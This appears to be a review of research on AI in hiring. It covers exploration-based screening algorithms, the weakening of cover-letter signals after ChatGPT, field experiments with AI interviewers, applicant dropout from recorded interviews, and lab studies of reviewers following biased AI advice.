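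A simplified example, in which applicants differ in only one detail, shows how the bonus works. Suppose a company has interviewed 1,000 people, 100 of them with music degrees, and estimates the chance of success at 10% for music graduates and 20% for everyone else. With α at 1.96, the formula gives music graduates a bonus of 0.19 and the others 0.02. Music graduates therefore rank first, with a score of 0.29 against 0.22. If the company then interviews 300 more music graduates and the estimate stays at 10%, their bonus shrinks to 0.08 and the others' rises to 0.04. Music graduates now rank second, with 0.18 against 0.24. The conventional algorithm would have ranked them second from the start, and the company would have learned little more about them.

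The company never used either algorithm. Li and colleagues replayed the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 onwards, let each algorithm pick as many people as the recruiters had, and updated it after every 100 applicants. They had no outcomes for applicants the recruiters had not interviewed (the selective labels problem), so they estimated in several ways how good the algorithms' choices were.

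The first comparison, limited to applicants who had interviews, was between the top half as ranked by each algorithm and the top half as ranked by a statistical model of the recruiters' preferences. The company had hired about 17% of the applicants whom only the conventional algorithm ranked in the top half, and 7% of those whom only the recruiter model ranked there. The exploring algorithm did about as well as the conventional one.

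The researchers covered everyone else by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the algorithms' picks. The first column below shows the resulting estimates.

| Who picks the interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters (actual) | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Conventional algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
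| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The weighting works only if recruiters had no good reasons for rejecting people that are missing from the records. This is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little more than the standard details from a web form. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters had been spotting weaknesses that the records don't show, the strict ones should have chosen better people, but their interviewees were no more likely to get a job than those of the lenient ones.

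The same lottery made it possible to compare borderline applicants, those who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high exploring scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. That gap is within the margin of error, so the case for the algorithms rests mainly on the other two comparisons.

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The conventional algorithm more than halved their share of interviews, and the exploring algorithm more than doubled it, although diversity was not an objective of either. Applicants from groups with few past examples got slightly larger bonuses on average. Some of the increase depended on the algorithm using race and gender, which raises legal problems. Without that information, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, with a small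 loss of quality. A racial quota on the conventional algorithm worked much worse, and the estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%. Because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, the algorithm had to pick people from a group even when the batch contained few strong candidates from that group.

These results are impressive, but "quality" here means that the company's interviewers liked the applicant and the applicant accepted the job. An algorithm could do well by selecting people who interview well, or people with few other offers. The researchers checked the second possibility by repeating the analysis for offers alone, and got similar results. The first was harder to test because they had performance ratings for only 180 of the hired workers. Among these, the people recruiters had been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating, and the algorithms' hiring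 scores had no clear relation to the ratings.

Neither algorithm's choices visibly improved with experience over the study's 16 months of applications, perhaps because the algorithms could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed. The extra diversity came from the bonus itself. The long-run benefit that justifies the bonus in theory appeared only in simulations with artificial changes in applicant quality.

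### When a tailored application becomes cheap

The applications in these studies all predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Tools that read applications depend on what the text reveals about the applicant, and language models have changed what it reveals.

Economists use the word "signal" for an action that takes effort or money and reveals something hard to observe. A letter tailored to one job is a signal if good applicants find it easier to write than weak ones do, because a larger share of the good ones will then write one. If 20 of 100 applicants are good, and 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest send a tailored letter, the employer gets 32 such letters, half of them from good applicants. If a writing tool then raises the two rates to 95% and 80%, the employer gets 83 tailored letters, and only 23% come from good applicants, hardly better than the 20% expected from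 picking at random. A generic letter is still a bad sign, but the employer can discard only 17 applications on that basis, compared with 68 before.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this change on Freelancer.com, a website where employers advertise one-off tasks and workers reply with a price and a short proposal. The study analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model rated each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker seemed to have read the job post. Proposals that workers had copied from earlier ones got no credit for tailoring.

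Before ChatGPT, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half on each application, but the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when spending longer on it, and more tailored proposals predicted successful completion of the job. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase in tailoring was worth about $15 and no longer predicted successful completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less time.

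The effect on the quality of the people hired is harder to observe, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from the earlier data and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to ask for more money, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price to judge by. Employers gained slightly because they paid lower wages. The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since real employers still put some value on tailoring in 2024.

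In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the launch of the website's AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers could not see who had used it. The researchers tracked 5.8 million applications over eight months and measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between a cover letter and the job post. Workers with the tool sent more tailored letters than those without it, and the gains were largest among people who had previously sent generic ones. Most users did little editing, and they submitted over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button to generate them.

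After the launch, the link between tailoring and a worker's chance of a callback, which on this website means a private message from the employer, weakened by 52%. It weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, so workers who still wrote their own letters probably got less for their effort (though some may have used ChatGPT). Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than first-time employers did. Access to the tool may have raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, but that estimate did not hold up in the researchers' robustness checks.

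The 52% fall comes from a before-and-after comparison of the whole market, with no unaffected employers as a control group. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the website's tool may not be the only cause. But Galdin and Silbert found a similar decline using a different measure over a longer period, so the result is unlikely to come from one way of scoring letters.

An experiment by Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright also found that when candidates had generative AI, evaluators were less able to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones. Their ability to do so fell by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School. The value of cover letters on Freelancer.com fell much more, but the two figures measure different things, and an evaluator who learns less from cover letters can still use other information. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study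 from Tilburg University, found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters.

### How cheap applications encourage automated screening

An employer that learns less from each application would need to read more carefully, but the number of applications is also rising. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average coding job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers seriously considered about 17, up from 12, but the share they considered fell by about 14 percentage points. In the imaginary example above, doubling the number of applicants would leave the employer with 166 tailored letters to read, compared with 32 originally.

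Writing tools may not account for all of that growth. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications in the months after the launch, perhaps because Freelancer.com caps how many each worker can send. Most job sites have no such limit. Cui and colleagues cite a report that applications on LinkedIn rose by 45% in a year, which many people attribute to generative AI.

Employers on Freelancer.com responded by relying more on workers' track records. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger after the writing tool arrived. An algorithm calculates that score from past jobs and reviews, and the website uses it to rank the applications employers see, so employers may partly have been following the automated ranking more closely. Overall hiring and wages did not change, so the shift seems to have affected who got the work more than how much work there was.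 Relying on track records puts newcomers at a disadvantage because they have no reviews. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

Few employers elsewhere have a public record of every applicant's past jobs, so they have more reason to use screening tools. Aka and colleagues suggest that employers are under pressure to use AI in hiring because they receive many applications and those applications are becoming less informative. This inference is reasonable, but none of the studies of AI-written applications followed employers to see whether they bought a screening tool as a result.

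A tool may also be slower to adapt than the people it replaces. Employers on Freelancer.com began to discount tailored letters within a month. A tool that scores how closely an application matches the wording of the job post would keep giving tailored letters high scores until someone changed it, and a language model may give higher scores to text that another language model wrote. Analyzing the same documents further cannot recover information they no longer contain, so an employer that wants to know more has to collect new evidence. Some now do this by having software interview the applicants.

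## Field experiments: AI interviews with real applicants

In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign real applicants to different hiring procedures, so a large difference in results probably comes from the procedures and not from the applicants. Hiring records rarely support that conclusion, because recruiters choose whom to interview and when to overrule a test.

In 2020, before language models could hold a conversation, Bo Cowgill reported one such experiment on software that screened résumés. According to Aka and colleagues, the software selected better candidates than human reviewers did and led to more interviews for people with nontraditional backgrounds. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, add that letting the software override human decisions affected how many candidates accepted offers and how productive they were. The newer experiments test software that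 collects new information by interviewing people, whereas Cowgill's software judged the same résumés that recruiters were already reading.

### A telephone interview conducted by software

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment covers 67,056 eligible applications made between March and June 2025 for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The jobs paid about $280 to $435 a month, and PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment contractor, was filling them for large American and European companies. Call centres lose staff quickly and applicants often approach several recruitment firms at once, so PSG screens out few people before the interview and tries to interview the rest fast.

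A computer assigned 40,103 applications to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two. The AI interviewer spoke to applicants by phone and told them at the start that it was software and that a person would make the decision. It followed the recruiters' guide, which covers eligibility and career goals, then experience, education and the applicant's questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills, and a PSG recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results before deciding whether to offer a job.

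| Out of every 1,000 applications | AI interviewer | Human recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 97 | 87 |
| Accepted it | 90 | 81 |
| Started the job | 66 | 56 |
| Still employed after a month | 54 | 46 |

These counts come from the August 2025 version of the study. In the latest version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, again report 12% more offers, and they find no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. Zhao and Wei, who cite the 2026 figures, put the increase at 18% for both job starts and one-month retention. (The 2025 version had 17% for retention.)

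The extra offers do not seem to have gone to weaker applicants, since 73% of the people who accepted an offer after an AI interview started work, compared with 69% after a human interview. The whole gain in retention arose before the first day of work. In the 2025 counts, about 82% of those who started were still employed a month later, whether an AI or a human had interviewed them. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that AI-interviewed people who had started the job were 6% more likely to stay, but the 6% figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

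Jabarian and Henkel think the AI interviewer collected better information than human recruiters did. They analysed 34,109 transcripts and found that half of the AI interviews covered at least ten of the interview guide's 14 topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Part of the gap arose because recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early when an applicant failed some requirement, while the AI did so in about 7%. Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI, which in human interviews is associated with a higher chance of an offer.

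Speed may also explain part of the gain. If so, an employer could get that part by adding recruiters. Applicants could have an AI interview almost at once, while those assigned to a recruiter waited longer and had more time to take a job elsewhere. The comparison counts everyone assigned to each group, including people who never finished an interview, so any applicants who left during the wait would lower the recruiter group's offer and start rates. Those rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

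### How the recruiters responded

After the experiment, PSG asked 173 of its recruiters to guess the outcome. Some 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality and 48% predicted lower retention, while 36% predicted fewer offers and only 15% predicted more. Unfamiliarity can't fully explain this pessimism, because 133 of the recruiters had already evaluated AI interviews. They may have been worried about their jobs, since 68% expected AI to have a major impact on them personally and only 12% expected the impact to be positive.

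When evaluating applicants, however, the recruiters gave slightly higher marks to AI interviews than to their own, an average of 2.01 against 1.90 on a three-point scale. They gave AI interviews fewer of the lowest marks and about the same number of the highest. Of the 61 recruiters who handled at least 25 interviews of each kind, 69% made offers more often after AI interviews.

Recruiters also relied less on interview marks when an AI had conducted the interview. Among applicants who came to a PSG office, an interview mark one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points after a human interview and about 7 after an AI interview. For an English test score one standard deviation higher, the effect rose from 11.5 points to 13.7, although that change is less certain statistically. The recruiters seem to have trusted interviews less when they had not conducted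 them themselves, and to have relied more on the English test instead.

The experiment changed both who conducted the interview and whether the recruiter judging it had taken part, which complicates the comparison. Recruiters judged the human interviews they had conducted themselves, but had no part in the AI interviews they judged. Some of the extra offers could therefore come from this separation between interviewing and judging. A recruiter who has just had an awkward phone call may be harsher than one who reads the transcript of it. An employer could test this by having one recruiter interview and another decide.

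Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as one of their own, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The backlog moved from scheduling interviews to evaluating them, so an employer that counts only the interviewing hours it no longer pays for will overestimate its savings.

The experiment covered one contractor, one country and one kind of job, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. On August 1, 2025, after the study had ended, he became PSG's chief AI economist, an unpaid position. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The researchers registered the trial in advance (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*) and uploaded a corrected analysis plan two and a half weeks after the trial began.

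### An AI report for the recruiter

Aka and colleagues studied an AI interviewer that also evaluates applicants. It belongs to the recruitment platform micro1, and two of the four researchers, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, are affiliated with the company. The tool interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, with a short coding task for technical jobs, and adapts its questions to the answers. It then writes a report rating each skill from "not familiar" to "senior" and giving an overall score out of 100. The company keeps the prompts and the scoring method secret.

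The first of their two experiments tests whether the report helps recruiters choose. The researchers advertised four technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. They randomly divided these applicants between recruiters who saw the report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based résumé score. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, of whom 108 attended the final interview. The hiring manager who interviewed them had not seen the reports and did not know which recruiter had chosen whom. Counting no-shows as failures, 46% of the people shortlisted with the report passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

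That difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 point to 34. The report probably helps, but the benefit could be trivial or large enough to more than double the pass rate. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics raises the estimate to 28.7 points. Recruiters with the report chose people with slightly lower résumé scores and much better skill ratings, as one would expect if the report gave them new information. But each recruiter saw applicants from only one group, so differences between recruiters may have contributed to the result.

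In the other experiment, the researchers built the AI interview into the normal hiring process for a junior software job with 34,493 applicants. They invited 25,536 of them to an AI interview and sent the other 8,957 straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. The hiring manager passed 19 from the AI group and 12 from the other group.

A difference of seven people is a gain of 20 percentage points, but the standard error is 11.8, so the 95% confidence interval includes zero (about −3 to 43). When the researchers shuffled the group labels at random, a gap this large appeared about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics gives a clearer gain of 26.2 points. Even a clear gain could have several causes, because the interview also changed which candidates remained, and the best 35 of 25,536 people should be slightly better than the best 35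 of 8,957. In the researchers' simulations, the larger group accounted for between 0 and 4.5 points.

Aka and colleagues think the interview works partly by checking whether applicants have the skills they list on their résumés. The job required three skills, and 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one that the software rated them "not familiar" with. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts, agreed with 96% of the software's ratings, and was stricter on the rest.

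The AI interview seems to add the most information when the résumé is short. Using the platform's past records, the researchers built statistical models to predict who would pass the final interview. For junior jobs, a model using résumé scores and similar details ranked a person who passed above a person who failed 62% of the time, and adding the AI ratings raised this to 79%. For other jobs, adding the ratings raised it from 78% to 86%. The researchers therefore regard their experimental results, which all concern junior technical jobs, as the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve.

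### Scoring recorded answers

Many employers use a simpler kind of AI interview, in which applicants read questions on a screen and record their answers. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested such interviews in 2024 with 3,296 applicants for jobs as programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies were customers of the interview platform used in the study.

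Four professional recruiters and the platform's own scoring software independently rated the 1,019 applicants who completed a recorded interview. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the software used only the transcripts. Its scoring model was trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts. Because it uses an older kind of language model than today's chatbots do, its results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

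To see whose ratings were better, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers used both scores together, the AI score kept nearly all of its predictive value, while the recruiters' score lost most of it. Among applicants who had been unemployed, the AI score also predicted who found work, but the recruiters' score hardly did.

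The software's advantage over the recruiters is uncertain. For both of these outcomes, it is significant only at the 10% level. It is clearer for the seniority of an applicant's latest job, but the researchers had not registered that outcome in advance, and people in senior jobs a year later may have been senior already. Both kinds of score were weak predictors, and the AI score accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who got a new job. Many large companies use the platform, so some applicants may have got their new jobs by scoring well on the same software elsewhere.

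Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' poorer performance to how they rated answers. A recruiter's rating of the first answer correlated above 0.8 with the ratings of each later answer, compared with about 0.5 for the software. Adding the recruiters' later ratings did little to improve predictions. Their scores also drifted over the working day and clustered between 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. These patterns come from only four recruiters.

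The software also gave its highest scores to different people than the recruiters did. Women were about 44% of all applicants and 41% of those who completed a recorded interview. Women made up 52% of the software's top quarter but 37% of the recruiters'. Applicants from underrepresented groups, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up 32% of those who completed the interview, 37% of the software's top quarter and 30% of the recruiters'. The software's only information about gender or race came from the words of the transcript. In this case, delegating the scoring would have made the shortlist more diverse, although the recorded interview had already driven some women away.

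### Who drops out

Avery and colleagues measured that loss by randomly assigning applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. Of those who had to schedule a live video interview with a person, 68% took part, and of those who had to record their answers, 40% finished. Compared with the link, recorded interviews cut continuation by 45 percentage points and live interviews by 17. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure is rough, but the gap between 68% and 40% is too large to be chance.

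Having a live interviewer seems to explain the difference, since the interviewer could ask only the same standard questions. Who would score the answers mattered much less. Telling applicants that software, rather than the hiring team, would evaluate their recording lowered completion by a statistically insignificant 3 percentage points. Asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6.

The recorded interview shrank the applicant pool by half without improving it, because the best candidates dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else. Among applicants whose résumés scored in the top tenth, 92% clicked the link and 44% completed a recorded interview. That loss of 47 percentage points was close to the 45 for all applicants. Aka and colleagues overstate the pattern when they describe the deterrence as concentrated among the most qualified.

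Avery and colleagues found that women and men were about equally likely to click the link, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. They found no similar gap by race. Women were also about 1.5 points more likely to drop out in the live pipeline that Aka and colleagues studied.

Losses in that pipeline were larger overall, as 19,133 people, or 75% of those invited, did not complete the AI interview. The employer had no rule that rejected them for this, and recruiters were free to shortlist them, but in practice recruiters did not consider them.

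Education, experience, gender and résumé score barely predicted who dropped out, together explaining less than 1% of the variation. Five months later, 16% of those who had not completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed it and failed. Aka and colleagues suggest that people who finish are searching harder for work. If so, the interview selects for motivation, which an employer may value. But it also selects for free time, since a motivated candidate with a full-time job or small children may not have 40 minutes for the interview.

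The interview also shifted work from the employer to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that it cut the recruiters' workload from about 160 hours to 82, while the roughly 6,400 people who completed it spent a total of about 4,170 hours on it. Applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour that recruiters saved, and nearly all of those applicants got nothing for it.

### Why applicants leave

To find out why recorded interviews put people off, Avery and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 606 people who had the right skills and said they would apply for the jobs. Half imagined being invited to a recorded video interview and half to a live one. On a scale from 0 to 10, the live group rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 8.8, and the recorded group at 8.0.

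People who imagined the recorded interview thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live one. This is a sensible inference, because a live interview takes up an employee's time, while software can interview everyone. An invitation to a live interview is therefore stronger evidence that the applicant has a real chance. Participants told that 75% of applicants had been invited rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 6.5 on average, compared with 8.5 for those told that only 3% had.

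Participants also rated the recorded interview as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 against 7.8. They did not expect it to take more time and effort, and discomfort with technology did not clearly predict who would drop out. Once the researchers accounted for these beliefs, the remaining difference between the two kinds of interview was small and not statistically significant. Another survey, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), found that job seekers were more inclined to withdraw the less they believed an employer had the right to use AI in this way (correlation −0.46). Both surveys measure what people say they would do.

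These answers suggest that an employer could keep more applicants by interviewing fewer of them and telling them so. None of these experiments tested this with real applicants, and it would remove part of the appeal of AI interviews for employers, who can use them to interview everyone who applies.

### Why 78% chose the AI interviewer

In the Philippines, by contrast, 78% of the applicants who chose between a recruiter and the AI interviewer picked the AI. These applicants faced a different decision from those in the other studies, which may explain the different result.

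| Study | What applicants had to do | The alternative | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | Talk to software for 10–20 minutes | The same interview with a recruiter | 78% chose the software |
| Aka and colleagues | Talk to software for 30–40 minutes, with a coding task | Skipping the interview, with little chance of a job | 25% completed it |
| Avery and colleagues | Record answers to five questions with nobody there | For other applicants, a click on a link or a live interview | 40% completed it |

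PSG's applicants had to be interviewed either way, so their choice shows which interviewer they preferred, not whether they would rather have skipped the interview. Convenience probably mattered a lot, because the AI interviewer was available at any time, including right after the invitation. Applicants who expected AI to harm them at work were less keen on the AI interviewer, but 65% of them still chose it.

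The way PSG offered the choice may have raised the share who picked the AI. Remote applicants who did not answer the invitation in time got a call from the AI interviewer, which explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Among remote applicants, 82% picked the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to an office, where a recruiter asked them in person. Most office applicants therefore picked the AI even without such a call.

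Applicants also seem to have tolerated the AI interviewer, though they found it less natural than talking to a recruiter. They were about equally likely to recommend the firm and rated the interview as equally fair. About 3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% after human interviews, though the higher figure comes from only about 20 people. These answers come from a survey that only 14% of recipients completed. Applicants' behaviour is better evidence than the survey. They accepted 92% of offers after AI interviews and 94% after human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In 5% of the AI interviews the applicant refused to keep talking to software, and in 7% the software failed.

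Interview software that replies may therefore put applicants off less than software that only records their answers. The comparison is rough because the studies also differ in country, type of job and length of interview, and no experiment has offered the same applicants both kinds of software.

### What an employer can learn from the choice

Applicants who chose the AI interviewer had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, averaging 3.1 against 3.4 out of 6 in English and 48 against 50 out of 100 in analytical skills. An employer could therefore infer something about applicants from their choice and use it. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi worked out the consequences in a model based on the same experiment, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

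In the model, applicants pick the interviewer they expect to make them look stronger. If the employer ignores this choice, it hires more people, including more poor matches, so applicants gain and the employer loses. If the employer takes the choice into account without applicants knowing, it hires better people, which helps able applicants at the expense of weaker ones. Once applicants realise this, they choose more carefully and the gains shrink, but weaker applicants still do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

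Letting applicants choose an AI interviewer can thus disadvantage those most likely to choose it. However, the differences in test scores are small, and the effects on employers and applicants are model estimates. PSG's recruiters could not see whether a remote applicant had chosen the AI interviewer or been assigned to it. Combining human and AI screening produced the best overall results in the researchers' simulations.

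### What offers, passes and retention leave out

Job offers reflect the opinions of recruiters, and passes in final interviews reflect those of hiring managers. In the experiments by Aka and colleagues, the hiring manager did not see the AI reports and so could not simply have copied them, but a fluent talker may impress both the software and the manager. Aka and colleagues have no data on how the people hired performed or how long they stayed.

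Retention for a month is closer to what an employer wants, but a month is short even for the high-turnover firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied. Avery and colleagues instead measure success on LinkedIn, so they count an applicant who joins a company and leaves for a better job within the year as a success, although an employer that wants people to stay would consider that hire a failure. But their method avoids much of the selective labels problem because it follows applicants whether or not a particular employer hired them.

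Interviews also give applicants information, and none of these outcomes measures how much they learned. In the Philippines, applicants asked the AI interviewer fewer questions than they asked recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel treat this as an advantage of the software, because in human interviews applicants who ask more questions are less likely to get an offer. But someone who asks about night shifts or the commute may be deciding whether to take the job. The AI-interviewed workers were no more likely to leave in the first month, so any harm was not immediate. A missed question could matter more for a job that people hold for years, or one that involves working closely with a manager they have not yet met.

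The experiments also show little about whether recruiters can catch the software's mistakes. Micro1's report includes a link to the video and full transcript of each interview, but Aka and colleagues note that recruiters mostly do not use it. The recruiters took the ratings as given, and they happened to be good. None of the researchers tested whether recruiters would notice a misleading report.

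## Laboratory experiments: whether human reviewers correct the tool

Laboratory experiments are a good way to test whether people notice a tool's mistakes, because the researchers control what the tool recommends. Many employers depend on human reviewers to notice them. In a 2024 Resume Builder survey, only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. Surati and colleagues found that recruiters often believe such reviews keep them in control, and some laws require human oversight.

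### Choosing with biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked him. In each of the remaining 1,526 trials, the participant chose two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers counted how often the two were white.

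Each participant judged four sets of candidates. The first came without advice, and the other three came in random order with recommendations the researchers had invented to imitate an AI system. Neutral advice recommended one white candidate and one from the other group. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group. Moderately biased advice favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had in a separate test (61% to 84% of the time, depending on the job and the groups compared). For some participants, the researchers reversed this bias.

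| Advice | Majority white, high-paid jobs | Majority white, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 9% | 14% |

Choices made with neutral advice did not differ significantly from choices made with no advice. With moderately biased advice, participants favoured each group about as often as the advice did. With severely biased advice, they followed it 85% to 91% of the time. The effect of severe bias is clear in every comparison, but three of the eight comparisons between moderately biased advice and neutral or no advice are not statistically significant.

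Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, argue that such advice threatens people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume that participants' unaided choices reflected their own beliefs and values, so a large shift away from those choices means that something else determined their decisions.

The shift is real, but the experiment's design weakens it as evidence of lost autonomy. Participants had to fill three places from four equally good candidates, so following a recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie if they had no cause to distrust it. Anyone who accepted both recommended candidates in the severe condition automatically chose a majority from the favoured group. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment does not show whether people would follow advice to pick someone clearly worse. Participants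 also saw only one set of candidates at each level of bias, so they could not spot a moderate bias from a pattern of recommendations.

The outcome for rejected applicants is the same whether the reviewer deferred to the tool or only used it to break a tie. An employer that relied on these reviewers to remove a tool's racial bias would have removed very little of it.

After the screening, participants rated the quality and importance of the advice. Those who considered it good or important tended to follow it more, but those with a low opinion of it could still be influenced. For high-paid jobs, people who called the advice poor still chose a white majority about 45 percentage points less often when it severely favoured non-white candidates than when they had no advice. Those who called the advice unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about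 race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise bias more easily when it is stereotypical. These results come from an exploratory analysis, and participants may have adjusted their opinions to fit choices they had already made. Experience of hiring and familiarity with AI did not help to predict participants' choices.

### Measuring agency

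The simplest measure of reviewers' agency is how often they agree with the tool, but accurate judges often agree without influencing each other. If a recruiter and a tool each make the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of applications even if the recruiter never sees the tool's advice.

Wilson and colleagues compared people's choices with the ones they make unaided, which gives better evidence of influence. But influence can be welcome, since a recruiter who changes their mind because the tool highlighted a qualification they had overlooked is still using their own judgement, and may judge the candidate better.

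If researchers know the right answer, they can also measure how accurate reviewers are when the tool is wrong. This is the most direct test of over-reliance, which means following advice one should have rejected. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no recommendation for 85 of 100 applications, and three people review its work.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the tool | Accuracy when the tool is right | Accuracy when the tool is wrong | Overall accuracy |
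|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0% | 85% |
| Overrides 15% at random | 85% | 85% | 15% | 74.5% |
| Overrides 10 mistakes and 5 correct recommendations | 85% | 94% | 67% | 90% |

The last two reviewers agree with the tool equally often, but one improves its decisions and the other makes them worse, so an employer that monitored only the override rate could not tell them apart. A reviewer's accuracy when the tool is wrong is also not enough by itself, because someone who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly.

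Advice can also change decisions without changing their accuracy. In an experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), some forms of AI advice led people to give a positive answer on less evidence, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. A recruiter affected in the same way would shortlist more people, both suitable and unsuitable.

### When the tool is more accurate

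Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people pay less attention to a better tool. The theory behind the experiment is that paying attention takes effort, so people do it only when a mistake is likely enough. Suppose a careful check always reveals the truth, but a recruiter thinks it is worth the effort only if the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If the tool is right 75% of the time, the recruiter checks and gets every decision right. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the recruiter accepts its advice and is right only 85% of the time, so the better tool leads to worse decisions.

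The experiment used applications built from an international survey of adult skills, which included each person's score on a mathematics test. Dell'Acqua advertised the work as an ordinary freelance job and hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each. They had to decide who was good enough at mathematics to interview, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to work without AI or with a tool that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate or practically perfect. Recruiters with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. All recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the main results cover the other 32.

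| Tool | Share of advice followed | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Practically perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent clearly more time on each application than those with the 85% tool, though they did not open significantly more of the applicant's details. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool. The experiment therefore shows that a tool with known weaknesses made people work harder, but not that a good tool made them work less than they would have alone.

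The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% tools could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.5). Recruiters did better with the 75% tool on a second measure, which also takes account of their confidence, but the difference was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result on time. Recruiters with the better tool made slightly better decisions than recruiters with none, though not significantly so. Collins quotes a popular book by Ethan Mollick that wrongly reports they made worse decisions.

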